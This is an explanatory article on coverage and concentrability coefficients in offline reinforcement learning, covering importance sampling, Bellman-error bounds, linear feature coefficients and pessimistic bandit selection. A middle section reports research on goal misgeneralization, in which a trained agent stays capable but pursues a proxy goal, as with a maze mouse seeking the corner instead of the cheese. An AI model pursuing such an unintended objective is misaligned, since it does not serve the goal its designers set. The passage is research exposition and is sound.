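# Coverage and concentrability coefficients as measures of training diversity

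## What problem do coverage and concentrability address?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward how to make sequences of decisions. Usually the agent learns by trying actions, in most cases inside a simulator, and comes to favour those that earn more reward. In offline reinforcement learning (called "batch" in older papers), the agent cannot experiment. It has to learn to act well from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes, so how well it can do depends on what the dataset contains. Coverage is the general term for how well a dataset represents the situations and actions that some other way of acting would lead to, and a concentrability coefficient is a number that measures it.

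Jiang and Xie (2025) survey the theory in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* and give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as the natural uses of offline reinforcement learning. In these settings the environment includes patients, users or students. They are hard to simulate accurately, and a learner that tries out poor treatments to discover that they are poor can do real harm. The normal running of the system already produces records of ordinary practice. These records show what people did, but the learner has to estimate what would have happened if they had done something else.

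### The setting

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a rule P(s' | s, a) for the probability that state s' comes next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action; how the agent got there makes no difference. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the policy's return is the expected discounted total of those rewards:

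J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Theorists call 1/(1 − γ), here 100, the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. If no reward exceeds R_max, the return cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ), written V_max. The value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. Most offline methods work by estimating it.

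A further object does much of the work in what follows. The occupancy of a policy, written d^π, is the distribution over states and actions that the policy visits, with later steps discounted:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the probabilities sum to one. A policy's return is its average reward under d^π, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same return under any reward function, and a policy's return depends only on the rewards at the state-action pairs it visits.

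The dataset consists of records of the form (state, action, reward, next state). In the simplest analyses, the records are independent draws, and the state and action in each come from a data distribution D.

### Why data from one policy may be of little use for another

In ordinary supervised learning, it is easy to estimate how often a classifier makes mistakes. For a classifier that labels photographs, we can run it on n photographs it has not seen and count the errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed error rate is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate. For 10,000 photographs and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is about 1.4 percentage points. It holds for any classifier because the classifier does not affect which photographs it is tested on.

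A policy influences which situations arise. If the doctors in a hospital's records never prescribed a certain drug, the records contain no information about its effects. If a policy prescribes that drug at the first visit, patients may also arrive at the second visit in conditions that no patient in the records ever reached, and the records don't show how even familiar treatments work in those conditions.

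Importance sampling is the classical way to evaluate one policy with trajectories from another. Let π_D be the policy that produced the data. For each recorded trajectory of H steps, compute the weight

[π(a₀ | s₀) / π_D(a₀ | s₀)] × … × [π(a_{H−1} | s_{H−1}) / π_D(a_{H−1} | s_{H−1})]

and multiply the recorded return by it. The average of these products is an estimate of J(π). The weight is the probability of the whole trajectory under π divided by its probability under π_D; the environment's own transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, so nobody needs to know them. As long as π_D gives some probability to every action that π might take, the estimate is correct on average.

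It can still be useless, because its variance may be enormous. Write C_A for the largest ratio π(a | s)/π_D(a | s) at any single step. The weight of a trajectory can then be as large as (C_A)^H, and the error of the estimate, as Jiang and Xie derive it, is of the order of

V_max × √( (C_A)^H × log(1/δ) / n )

for n trajectories. To hold the error steady, the number of trajectories has to grow like (C_A)^H, exponentially in the horizon. This is the "curse of horizon". For H = 1 it does no harm, and companies do use importance sampling for one-step problems such as choosing which article to show a visitor. It also does little harm when C_A is no more than about 1 + 1/H, since the product then stays below 2.72, but a policy that close to the old one is hardly worth evaluating. Nor can careful data collection remove the problem. Someone who designs π_D without knowing which policy will need evaluation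 can do no better than to choose actions uniformly at random, and C_A then equals the number of actions.

### Covering states and actions instead of trajectories

Jiang and Xie's test case helps separate real difficulty from difficulty that comes from the method. It has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The data come from a policy that picks an action by tossing a fair coin at each step, and the policy to evaluate always takes the first action.

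With a horizon of 30 steps, a recorded trajectory matches the new policy only if the coin came up the right way 30 times in a row, which happens about once in a billion trajectories. A matching trajectory gets a weight of about a billion, and every other one gets a weight of zero, even if 29 of its 30 choices were right. With a million trajectories, the chance that any of them matches is about one in a thousand, and if none does, the estimate is exactly zero. Yet a million trajectories contain about 15 million trials of the first action. Averaging the rewards from those trials and adding up the discounted total would give an excellent estimate.

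The simpler calculation succeeds because it uses the state. There are exponentially many sequences of actions, but all of them pass through the same place, and by the Markov assumption what the agent learned there on one trajectory holds on every other. Importance sampling makes no use of states and in effect treats the problem as an ever-branching tree. (This has one advantage: the method also works when the agent cannot observe the full state.) What the simpler calculation requires is that the data contain the states and actions that the new policy visits, and the concentrability coefficient measures exactly this:

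C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / D(s, a)

The fraction is the density ratio, which compares how often the policy visits a state and action with how often the data contain it. By convention, 0/0 counts as 0, and the coefficient is infinite if the policy ever visits a state and action that the data don't contain. In the example, the policy always takes the first action and half of the data is on that action, so C_π = 2. It stays at 2 whether the horizon is 30 or 3,000, while (C_A)^H would have about 900 digits at a horizon of 3,000. In guarantees for methods that estimate value functions, C_π replaces that exponential factor.

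Covering states is easier than covering trajectories only to the extent that trajectories share states. If every history of actions leads to a different state, the states form a tree, and covering them is as hard as covering trajectories.

### Where the coefficient came from

The idea came from a mismatch in the analysis of dynamic programming, which computes a value function by repeated updates, rather than from work on offline data. In a large problem each update is only approximate, because an algorithm such as least-squares regression fits a function to updated values at a sample of states. In the older theory, the error of each fit was its largest error over all states. If that never exceeds ε, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most 2γε/(1 − γ)², which is 180ε for a discount factor of γ = 0.9. But regression makes the average error small, and a function with a tiny average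 error can be badly wrong in a few states.

*Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (Munos, 2003) replaced the worst-case error with a mean-square error, and *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) did the same for value iteration. Regression controls the average error over the data distribution, but the error that matters is the average over the distribution of states that policies reach. Some factor has to relate the two distributions, and Munos called it a concentration coefficient.

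The 2007 paper compares a crude version of the coefficient with a finer one. The crude version, which Munos had introduced in the earlier work, is the largest probability of moving to any state in a single transition, divided by that state's share of the data. The finer version takes the largest such ratio c(m) that any sequence of policies could produce after m steps, and forms a discounted average over m. Munos's example is a chain of N states with uniform data, where the agent steps left or right and each step succeeds with probability 0.9. An agent at the end of the chain stays there with certainty, so the one-step coefficient is N and the resulting bound is no better than the old one. For the finer coefficient, the worst policy always goes left, but probability builds up at the end state only gradually, and c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m. The discounted average is then at most 1 + 0.9γ/(1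 − γ), or 9.1 for γ = 0.9, regardless of the number of states.

*Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) turned this into bounds on how many samples an algorithm needs in continuous state spaces, and referred to the "concentrability" of future-state distributions. The learner could still use a simulator to sample transitions from any state. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2008) gave the learner only a single trajectory of an existing policy, which is close to what is now called offline reinforcement learning.

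Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári argued in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (2010) that the largest ratio is too severe a summary, and replaced it with the root of the mean squared ratio, averaged over the data. If the data are uniform over N states and a policy drifts to one state and stays there, the maximum tends to N and their coefficient tends to √N. This reduction comes entirely from taking the root, because the mean square also tends to N. Averaging helps more when a policy spends 99 per cent of its time where the data are plentiful and 1 per cent in a state that it visits a hundred times as often as the data do. The maximum is then 100, while the mean square is about 2.

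Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, returned to a plain maximum. Their coefficient C (they spell it "concentratability") bounds the density ratio for every distribution that any policy can produce at any step. They then asked whether such an assumption is necessary. An algorithm obviously fails if the important data is withheld, so they let the algorithm choose its data distribution. The environment is a tree in which every leaf gives a reward half the time, except one that gives it slightly more often. With two actions and 20 steps, there are just over a million leaves. However the data is spread, some leaf receives less than a millionth of it, and some policy goes straight to that leaf, so the coefficient exceeds a million for every possible dataset. Chen and Jiang proved that no algorithm can find a near-optimal policy in such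 trees with a number of samples polynomial in the horizon. Coverage therefore depends partly on the environment, and no choice of data can make it good in an environment that branches like this tree. The paper also shows that a small coefficient is possible even when the number of observations is unlimited. For example, if an agent sees camera images that are all generated by a small number of hidden positions, some data distribution achieves a coefficient equal to the number of positions times the number of actions.

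All these definitions except C_π take the worst case over policies. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* argues that a few bad policies can then make the coefficient exponentially large.

That 2020 paper gives the example of a slot machine with two arms, where the data contain many pulls of the good arm and very few of the bad one. The good arm is easy to find, but a coefficient over all policies must also account for the policy that pulls the bad arm. Later theory therefore distinguishes all-policy coverage, a bound for every policy under consideration, from single-policy coverage, a bound for one chosen policy, usually the optimal one.

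### From missing data to unintended objectives

Offline reinforcement learning theory treats the reward function as given and concerns whether an agent can learn to obtain high reward. AI safety researchers have studied a failure in which the agent becomes competent but pursues the wrong goal.

The intended objective R is the reward function that the designer wants the agent to pursue. A proxy objective R' is a different reward function that nearly agrees with R on the training data. A policy's regret is the best policy's return minus that policy's return, both under R. Offline theory uses the same quantity, which *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) calls suboptimality. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy objective there.

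*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) illustrates this with a mouse in a maze. The designer rewards the mouse for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same behaviour in almost every maze. Suppose that the cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 training mazes, and that returns run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.01 in training, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may produce either a cheese-seeking or a corner-seeking mouse. In mazes where the cheese is always far from the corner, the corner-seeking mouse may get almost no return. It can still navigate these mazes well, so it fails because of its goal rather than a lack of capability.

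Goal misgeneralization has a narrower and a broader definition. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) requires that the agent earn little reward in the new environment and that its behaviour there look more like the pursuit of some reward function than like the output of an arbitrary policy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to learning systems of any kind and adds that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. This second definition concerns only behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally. Both papers stress that the failure can occur when the reward function is correct, as it was for the mouse, which never received a reward for an empty corner.

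Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not afterwards. Variety can therefore enable goal misgeneralization by teaching those skills, or prevent it by breaking the correlation. Thousands of different maze layouts teach a mouse to navigate, but if the cheese is always in the corner, they do not distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. A count of distinct environments would miss this problem, but a density ratio might detect it, because it compares the training data with the states a particular policy visits.

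Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace proxy objectives to "incomplete coverage of the environment space" in training. This closely resembles the older problem in offline reinforcement learning, since in both cases a small average error on the data conceals a large error where the data are thin. But a concentrability coefficient belongs to a policy, while the aim here is to exclude an objective, which many policies may serve equally well. Offline reinforcement learning theory also studies whether the data contain enough information for a well-chosen algorithm to succeed, whereas Langosco and colleagues expect the outcome to depend mostly on which of the objectives that fit the training data a given algorithm tends to learn. It is therefore an open question whether a number that measures how well data cover a policy can also show which unintended objectives training has excluded.

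## How does a concentrability coefficient turn small error on the data into a guarantee?

We can measure how well a value function fits its training data, but it is harder to tell how far it misjudges a policy that visits different states and actions. The standard derivation uses the first error to bound the second in three steps. The concentrability coefficient enters at the step that switches between the policy's distribution and the data distribution.

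### The error in an estimated value

Let f be a learned estimate of the value function Q^π. Comparing the two directly is impossible, since nobody knows Q^π. But Q^π satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value now equals the reward now plus the discounted value one step later. Write T^π for the operation on the right-hand side,

(T^π f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ f(s', a') ]

where s' is the next state and a' is the action π takes there. Q^π is the only function that T^π leaves unchanged. For any other f, the difference f − T^π f is the Bellman error, one number for each state and action.

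Averaging f over the starting states and the first actions of π gives an estimate of the policy's return, written J_f(π). Its error has an exact formula, which Jiang and Xie use as the starting point of their analysis:

J_f(π) − J(π) = E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ] / (1 − γ)

The proof needs one property of the occupancy d^π. Every visit is either the start of a trajectory or comes one step after another visit, so for any f

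E_{d^π}[ f(s, a) ] = (1 − γ) J_f(π) + γ E_{d^π}[ f(s', a') ]

We move the last term to the left, then subtract the average reward, which is (1 − γ)J(π), from both sides. The left side becomes the average Bellman error, and the right side becomes (1 − γ) times the error in the return.

The simplest case has one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 10. If f gives 10.5, one application of T^π gives 1 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 10.45, so the Bellman error is 0.05. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 recovers the full value error of 0.5. The value error is ten times the Bellman error because it is the discounted sum of the Bellman errors at every step.

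The formula contains no absolute values, so positive and negative errors can cancel. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) points out that most analyses discard this cancellation. It also extends the formula to a learner that acts greedily on a value function. The greedy policy's shortfall against a comparison policy is at most the sum of two average Bellman errors, one under each policy's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. Errors therefore matter wherever either policy goes, although pessimism can remove the need for small errors where the learned policy goes.

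### Moving the error from the data to the policy

Training can make the Bellman error small on average over the data distribution D, while the formula needs it to be small under d^π. For any function e that is never negative,

E_{d^π}[e] = Σ D(s, a) × [d^π(s, a) / D(s, a)] × e(s, a) ≤ C_π × E_D[e]

because no density ratio exceeds C_π. This inequality involves nothing specific to reinforcement learning. It holds for every such function at once, including one that an algorithm selected after seeing the data, and it applies to differences between reward functions just as well.

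Applied to the squared Bellman error, it gives the chain

|J_f(π) − J(π)|
≤ E_{d^π}[ |f − T^π f| ] / (1 − γ)
≤ √( E_{d^π}[ (f − T^π f)² ] ) / (1 − γ)
≤ √C_π × √( E_D[ (f − T^π f)² ] ) / (1 − γ)

Taking absolute values loses the cancellation between positive and negative errors. The step to squares holds because an average never exceeds the root mean square, and the last line changes the distribution.

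If the root mean squared Bellman error on the data is 0.01, C_π = 25 and γ = 0.9, the value error is at most √25 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 10, so this bound is five per cent of the range. With data from the policy itself, C_π would be 1 and the bound would be 0.1.

The value error can equal the bound of 0.5. Suppose the policy spends all its time in a region that makes up 4 per cent of the data, and its visits are distributed within that region in the same way as the data, so that the ratio is 25 throughout. Suppose also that f has a Bellman error of 0.05 everywhere in the region and none outside it. The mean squared error on the data is 0.04 × 0.0025 = 0.0001, so the root mean squared error is 0.01, and the value error is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. If the Bellman error were instead +0.05 on half of the policy's visits and −0.05 on the other half,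 the value error would be zero, but the bound would still be 0.5.

### How many records the guarantee needs

The guarantee requires the Bellman error to be small on the data. Directly minimising the average squared difference between f(s, a) and r + γf(s', a') over the records fails to ensure this, even with unlimited data, because the next state s' is partly random. The average squared difference equals the average squared Bellman error plus the average variance of r + γf(s', a'), which depends on f. Minimising the total therefore favours functions that vary little between the possible next states, whether or not they are right.

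Drawing two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, but only a simulator can do that. Antos and colleagues found a remedy for fixed data. For each candidate f, fit a second function g to the same targets and subtract its loss, which estimates the variance. This works if the function class F contains T^π f for every f in F, a condition known as Bellman completeness. Under that condition, and with n independent records, the selected f satisfies with probability at least 1 − δ

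√( E_D[ (f − T^π f)² ] ) ≲ V_max × √( log(|F|/δ) / n )

where |F| is the number of functions in the class and ≲ hides a constant factor. Putting this into the chain gives the standard guarantee:

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≲ V_max / (1 − γ) × √( C_π × log(|F|/δ) / n )

For a class of a million functions and 95 per cent confidence, the logarithm is about 17. If V_max = 10 and we ignore the hidden constant, reaching a root mean squared Bellman error of 0.01 takes about 17 million records. The bound depends on n and C_π only through n/C_π, so with a coefficient of 25, 25 million records give the same guarantee as one million records from the policy itself.

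The coefficient multiplies the misfit of the function class as well as the sampling error, and more data reduces only the sampling error. If no function in the class has a root mean squared Bellman error below 0.01, the bound in the example never falls below 0.5, however much data is collected. Xie and Jiang devised an algorithm for which the coefficient multiplies only the sampling error. It searches for a function whose average Bellman error stays small under many reweightings of the data, and it requires a second function class that can represent density ratios.

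The derivation pools all time steps into a single occupancy, whereas Munos's coefficients treat each step separately. Xie and Jiang use a long chain of states with only one available action to show how much larger the per-step coefficients can be. The data come from the only possible policy, so they cover every state it visits and C_π = 1. But at step t the agent is certain to be in one particular state, which makes up only (1 − γ)γ^t of the data. Each per-step ratio is therefore at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

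### Averaging the density ratio

The maximum ratio is the usual definition of concentrability. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, take its largest value over a whole class of policies, and a recent monograph, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), develops its offline theory around the maximum ratio for the optimal policy. The alternative that Farahmand and colleagues proposed, averaging the squared ratio, also fits this derivation. Write w for the density ratio d^π/D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any error function e satisfies

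|E_{d^π}[e]| = |E_D[w e]| ≤ √( E_D[w²] ) × √( E_D[e²] )

so the second moment E_D[w²] can replace C_π in the guarantee. It is never the larger of the two. Since w ≤ C_π everywhere and the average of w over the data is 1, E_D[w²] ≤ C_π × E_D[w] = C_π. (Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions?*, print this inequality the wrong way round.)

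The second moment is also a familiar statistical quantity in light disguise. The chi-squared divergence between d^π and D is the average of (w − 1)² over the data. Expanding the square gives

χ²(d^π, D) = E_D[w²] − 2 E_D[w] + 1 = E_D[w²] − 1

so the second moment is one plus the chi-squared divergence. It equals 1 exactly when the data have the same distribution as the policy's visits.

How much using the mean square instead of the maximum lowers the bound depends on where the large ratios are. In the earlier example, the maximum ratio is 100 and the mean square is about 2. With a Bellman error of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, using the mean square lowers the bound from 1.0 to 0.14. For the policy confined to 4 per cent of the data, the maximum and the mean square are both 25, so the bound stays the same.

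The difference can be infinite. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. The ratio of their densities grows without limit in one tail, but their chi-squared divergence is finite. A finite value can still be large. The second moment of the ratio is about 2.7 when the means are one standard deviation apart and about 8,100 when they are three apart. Both the second moment and the maximum are infinite whenever the policy visits a state and action that the data never contain.

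### Counting only the errors that can occur

Both coefficients so far protect against every conceivable error function. A learner that picks f from a class F can only make errors of the form f − T^π f with f in F, and many patterns of error may be impossible. Jiang and Xie set out two coefficients that exploit this:

C_sq = max over f in F of E_{d^π}[ (f − T^π f)² ] / E_D[ (f − T^π f)² ]

C_avg = max over f in F of ( E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ] )² / E_D[ (f − T^π f)² ]

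C_sq and C_avg differ only in the numerator. C_sq squares the error at each state and action and then averages. C_avg averages before squaring, so errors of opposite sign can cancel, as they can in the exact formula.

If F were so rich that any error function could occur, C_sq would equal the maximum ratio, because the worst error would sit entirely on the pair with the largest ratio. C_avg would equal the second moment, because an error proportional to w turns the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality into an equality. (Jiang and Xie's closing remarks give the second moment as the limit of both, but this is correct only for C_avg.) The ordering follows:

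C_avg ≤ C_sq ≤ C_π and C_avg ≤ E_D[w²] ≤ C_π

C_sq can be larger than the second moment when the class is rich, but when the class is narrow, C_sq can be finite while the second moment is infinite. The largest ratio between the probabilities of whole trajectories is at least C_π. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) give a short proof for problems with a fixed number of steps in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. The probability of visiting a state and action is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories through it, and a ratio of two sums cannot exceed the largest ratio of their matching terms.

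C_avg gives the smallest available upper bound, and it also appears in a lower bound. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, write it as one plus a chi-squared divergence "restricted" to a function class. They proved that a regression method using N recorded transitions evaluates a policy over H steps with an error of order H² × √(C_avg/N). They also proved that, for any estimator, some small change to the environment produces an error of about that size. This lower bound assumes that the data-collecting policy has some chance of moving to both high-value and low-value states from anywhere. Under that assumption, C_avg comes close to measuring how hard it is to estimate the policy's value, whereas C_π may greatly overstate the difficulty.

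The same idea works for methods that learn a model of the environment instead of a value function. The coefficient compares the model's errors where the policy goes with its errors on the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) discusses two versions of this coefficient. One takes the worst case over models consistent with the data and never exceeds the density-ratio coefficient. The other is a Bayesian version that averages over plausible models and never exceeds the worst-case version.

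### Linear features

C_sq and C_avg are hard to interpret for a general function class, but they simplify when the class is linear. Suppose that a vector φ(s, a) of d features describes each state and action, and that every function in the class is a weighted sum of those features. Bellman completeness then makes the Bellman errors weighted sums of the features too. Let Σ_D be the average of φφᵀ over the data, Σ_π its average under d^π, and φ̄ the average feature vector under d^π. Then

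C_sq ≤ max over u of (uᵀ Σ_π u) / (uᵀ Σ_D u)

C_avg ≤ φ̄ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ̄

The relative condition number bounds C_sq. It compares how strongly the policy and the data load on each direction u of feature space, and takes the worst case. *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) calls bounding it a considerably weaker assumption than bounding density ratios. The mean-feature coefficient, φ̄ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ̄, requires the data to cover only the direction φ̄. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) calls it the tightest known coefficient for estimating a policy's return. If every state-action pair has its own yes-or-no feature, the relative condition number becomes the maximum ratio defined earlier, and the mean-feature coefficient becomes the second moment.

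A small example shows how much the two kinds of coefficient can differ. A doctor makes one decision, the dose of a drug, and x is the difference from the standard dose. Half of the records have x = −1 and the other half have x = +1. The features are (1, x), so the function class consists of straight lines. Suppose the true response to the dose is also a straight line. Over the records, the average of x is 0 and the average of x² is 1, so Σ_D is the identity matrix.

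If a policy always gives the standard dose, x = 0, which never appears in the records, the maximum ratio and the second moment are both infinite. The policy's feature vector is (1, 0), and both linear coefficients equal 1, as they would if the records had come from the policy itself, because any line that is accurate at −1 and +1 is also accurate halfway between. For a policy that always gives dose x, both linear coefficients are 1 + x². They equal 10 at x = 3, well outside the recorded doses, so the guarantee weakens as the policy extrapolates further.

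The two linear coefficients differ for a policy that gives x = −2 to half of its patients and x = +2 to the rest. Its average feature vector is again (1, 0), so the mean-feature coefficient is 1. But Σ_π has diagonal entries 1 and 4, so the relative condition number is 4. If the fitted line has the wrong slope, it overestimates the outcome at one dose and underestimates it at the other by the same amount. These errors cancel in the estimate of the average outcome, but the estimates for individual patients can be badly wrong.

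A third linear version, the expected feature norm, averages φᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ over the policy's visits without averaging the features first. In the same example it is 5. *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2023) compares these versions and shows that the expected norm exceeds the mean-feature coefficient by the variance of the policy's features after rescaling by the data (here 5 − 1 = 4). The expected norm lies between the relative condition number and d times that number. It can exceed the maximum ratio. For example, when the data come from the policy itself, the expected norm is d and the maximum ratio is 1. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) extends this version to nonlinear classes by finding the worst pair of functions separately at each state and action.

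Feature coefficients also help decide how much data to label. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) measures how many reward labels an offline dataset needs by multiplying the relative condition number for the optimal policy by the number of independent feature directions in the data. If the data miss a direction that the optimal policy uses, the product is infinite and no choice of labels can make up for the missing direction.

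### When the features are wrong or hard to tell apart

The coefficient of 1 for the standard dose depends on the assumption that the response is a straight line. Suppose the true response has an additional term c(1 − x²), which is zero at both recorded doses. A straight line still fits the records perfectly, however many there are, but is wrong by c at the standard dose. If the doctor allows for curvature by adding x² as a third feature, the coefficient for the standard dose rises from 1 to infinity on the same records. A density ratio doesn't depend on any such assumption about the response, and for this dataset it is infinite with or without the third feature.

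The opposite problem arises when the data visit the right states but the features barely distinguish them. In an example by Duan and Wang, the data contain a good state and a bad state equally often. The recorded actions have features (z, 1 − z) in the good state and (1 − z, z) in the bad one, and the policy being evaluated stays in the good state with features (1, 0). The mean-feature coefficient is 1 + 1/(2z − 1)², which equals 5 at z = 0.75 and 101 at z = 0.55. At z = 0.5 the recorded actions have the same features in both states, so the coefficient is infinite even though the data visit both states equally often.

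Both linear bounds also rely on Bellman completeness. Amortila and colleagues derived a replacement coefficient that assumes only realizability, meaning that the class contains the true value function. It has the same form as the mean-feature coefficient but replaces φ̄ with another vector. To compute that vector, one uses the data to fit the best linear prediction of the next step's features from the current ones, then applies the prediction repeatedly from the start. If Bellman completeness holds, the prediction is exact and the result is φ̄. Otherwise the predicted features can grow without limit even though the real ones stay bounded, so good coverage also requires that the current features predict the next ones reasonably well.

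### What each version leaves out

The table gives the values for the policy that splits its patients between x = −2 and x = +2, with records at −1 and +1.

| Coefficient | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | infinite | how rarely the policy visits the worst-covered pair; any similarity between pairs |
| Second moment of the ratio | infinite | any similarity between pairs |
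| Expected feature norm | 5 | differences that the features do not express; cancellation between errors |
| Relative condition number | 4 | differences that the features do not express; cancellation between errors |
| Mean-feature coefficient | 1 | differences that the features do not express; errors that cancel over the policy's visits |

Some analyses use a cruder measure, the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D, which does not depend on the policy. If each state-action pair has its own yes-or-no feature, this measure is at least as large as the number of pairs, even if the policy visits only a few of them. It also depends on the units of the features. Amortila and colleagues raise this objection to a closely related matrix, whose smallest singular value changes when all features are multiplied by a constant, even though the data contain the same information.

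A smaller coefficient can give a weaker guarantee or require more data. A small C_avg guarantees an accurate estimate of one policy's return, but not of the value function at particular states. Jiang and Xie note that accuracy across a chosen set of states requires C_sq coverage for trajectories that start from those states. *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* gives an algorithm with a guarantee in terms of the mean-feature coefficient, but the number of records needed grows with the square of that coefficient and the inverse fourth power of the permitted error. Halving the permitted error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the standard guarantee. The guarantee also requires the algorithm to know Σ_D.

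The choice of coefficient determines what "diverse data" means. Under the maximum ratio, the data are diverse enough if they contain every state and action the policy visits, in adequate proportion. In the example of the mouse and the cheese, if each maze layout counts as a different state, a single new wall makes the coefficient infinite, even for a mouse that has learned exactly what its designer intended.

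We can now describe the end of each episode by two features, whether the mouse is at the cheese and whether it is in the corner. Suppose the data come from a mouse that always reaches the cheese, which is in the corner in 99 of 100 mazes. For a policy that reaches the cheese in mazes where it is never in the corner, the mean-feature coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100, regardless of how many wall layouts the data include. If the cheese had always been in the corner in the data, the coefficient would be infinite. But if the designer overlooks the corner and records only whether the mouse is at the cheese, the coefficient is 1 for both datasets. The data then look perfectly diverse, although a neural network that sees the whole maze can still learn to go to the corner.

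## When must the data cover every policy, and when is one policy enough?

The guarantee above applies to the value of one policy fixed in advance. Finding a good policy is harder because the learner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, which favors policies whose values are overestimated. How much the data must cover depends on whether the learner corrects for this bias.

### How one lucky sample misleads a learner

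Suppose again that a slot machine has two arms and each pull pays either 1 or 0. Arm A pays with probability 0.8, and the data contain 1,000 pulls of it. Arm B pays with probability 0.2, and the data contain a single pull, which happened to pay. The average payout in the data is about 0.8 for A and 1 for B. A learner that picks the arm with the higher average therefore picks B, and earns 0.6 less per pull, on average, than it would with A.

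With one neglected arm, this happens a fifth of the time. With 20 such arms and one pull of each, the probability that at least one of them gave a reward is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. A larger dataset may not help. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that for every sample size from 500 upwards there is a bandit (a one-step problem like this) in which the best arm makes up over 90 per cent of the data, yet choosing the arm with the highest average still gives almost 0.3 less reward in expectation than choosing the best arm. The bandit has to change with the sample size, because on any fixed bandit the averages become accurate as the data grow.

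Write R(a) for the true mean of arm a, R̂(a) for its average in the data, a* for the best arm and â for the arm with the highest average. Since R̂(a*) ≤ R̂(â),

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ [R(a*) − R̂(a*)] + [R̂(â) − R(â)]

The first bracket is how far the best arm's estimated value falls below its true value, which is small if the data contain many pulls of that arm. The second is how far the chosen arm's estimated value exceeds its true value. Nobody knows in advance which arm will be chosen, so a guarantee has to allow for the largest error over all arms.

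In a bandit, the concentrability coefficient C_π of the policy that always pulls one arm is the reciprocal of that arm's share of the data. With 1,000 pulls of arm A and one of arm B, the coefficient is 1.001 for A and 1,001 for B. The standard guarantee depends on n/C_π, where n is the total number of pulls, so here it depends on the number of pulls of the policy's arm. A guarantee based on the largest coefficient is therefore as weak as if the learner had one record instead of 1,001.

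### Choosing by the lower confidence bound

The remedy is to rank the arms by the lower end of a confidence interval. Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract from each average the penalty

b(a) = √( log(2k/δ) / (2N(a)) )

where N(a) is the number of pulls of arm a and k is the number of arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true mean lies within b(a) of its average. For two arms and 95 per cent confidence, the penalty is 0.047 for A and 1.48 for B. The lower bounds are then about 0.75 and −0.48, and the learner chooses A.

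Let R⁻(a) = R̂(a) − b(a), and let â now be the arm with the highest R⁻. If all the intervals contain the true means,

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*) ≤ 2b(a*)

The first step holds because the lower bound for â is valid. The second holds because the learner follows the principle of pessimism and chooses â as the action with the highest lower bound. The last step uses only the width of the interval for a*. In the example, the learner loses at most 0.094, however little data there is on B. The interval for B has to be valid but can be very wide, so one pull of B is enough.

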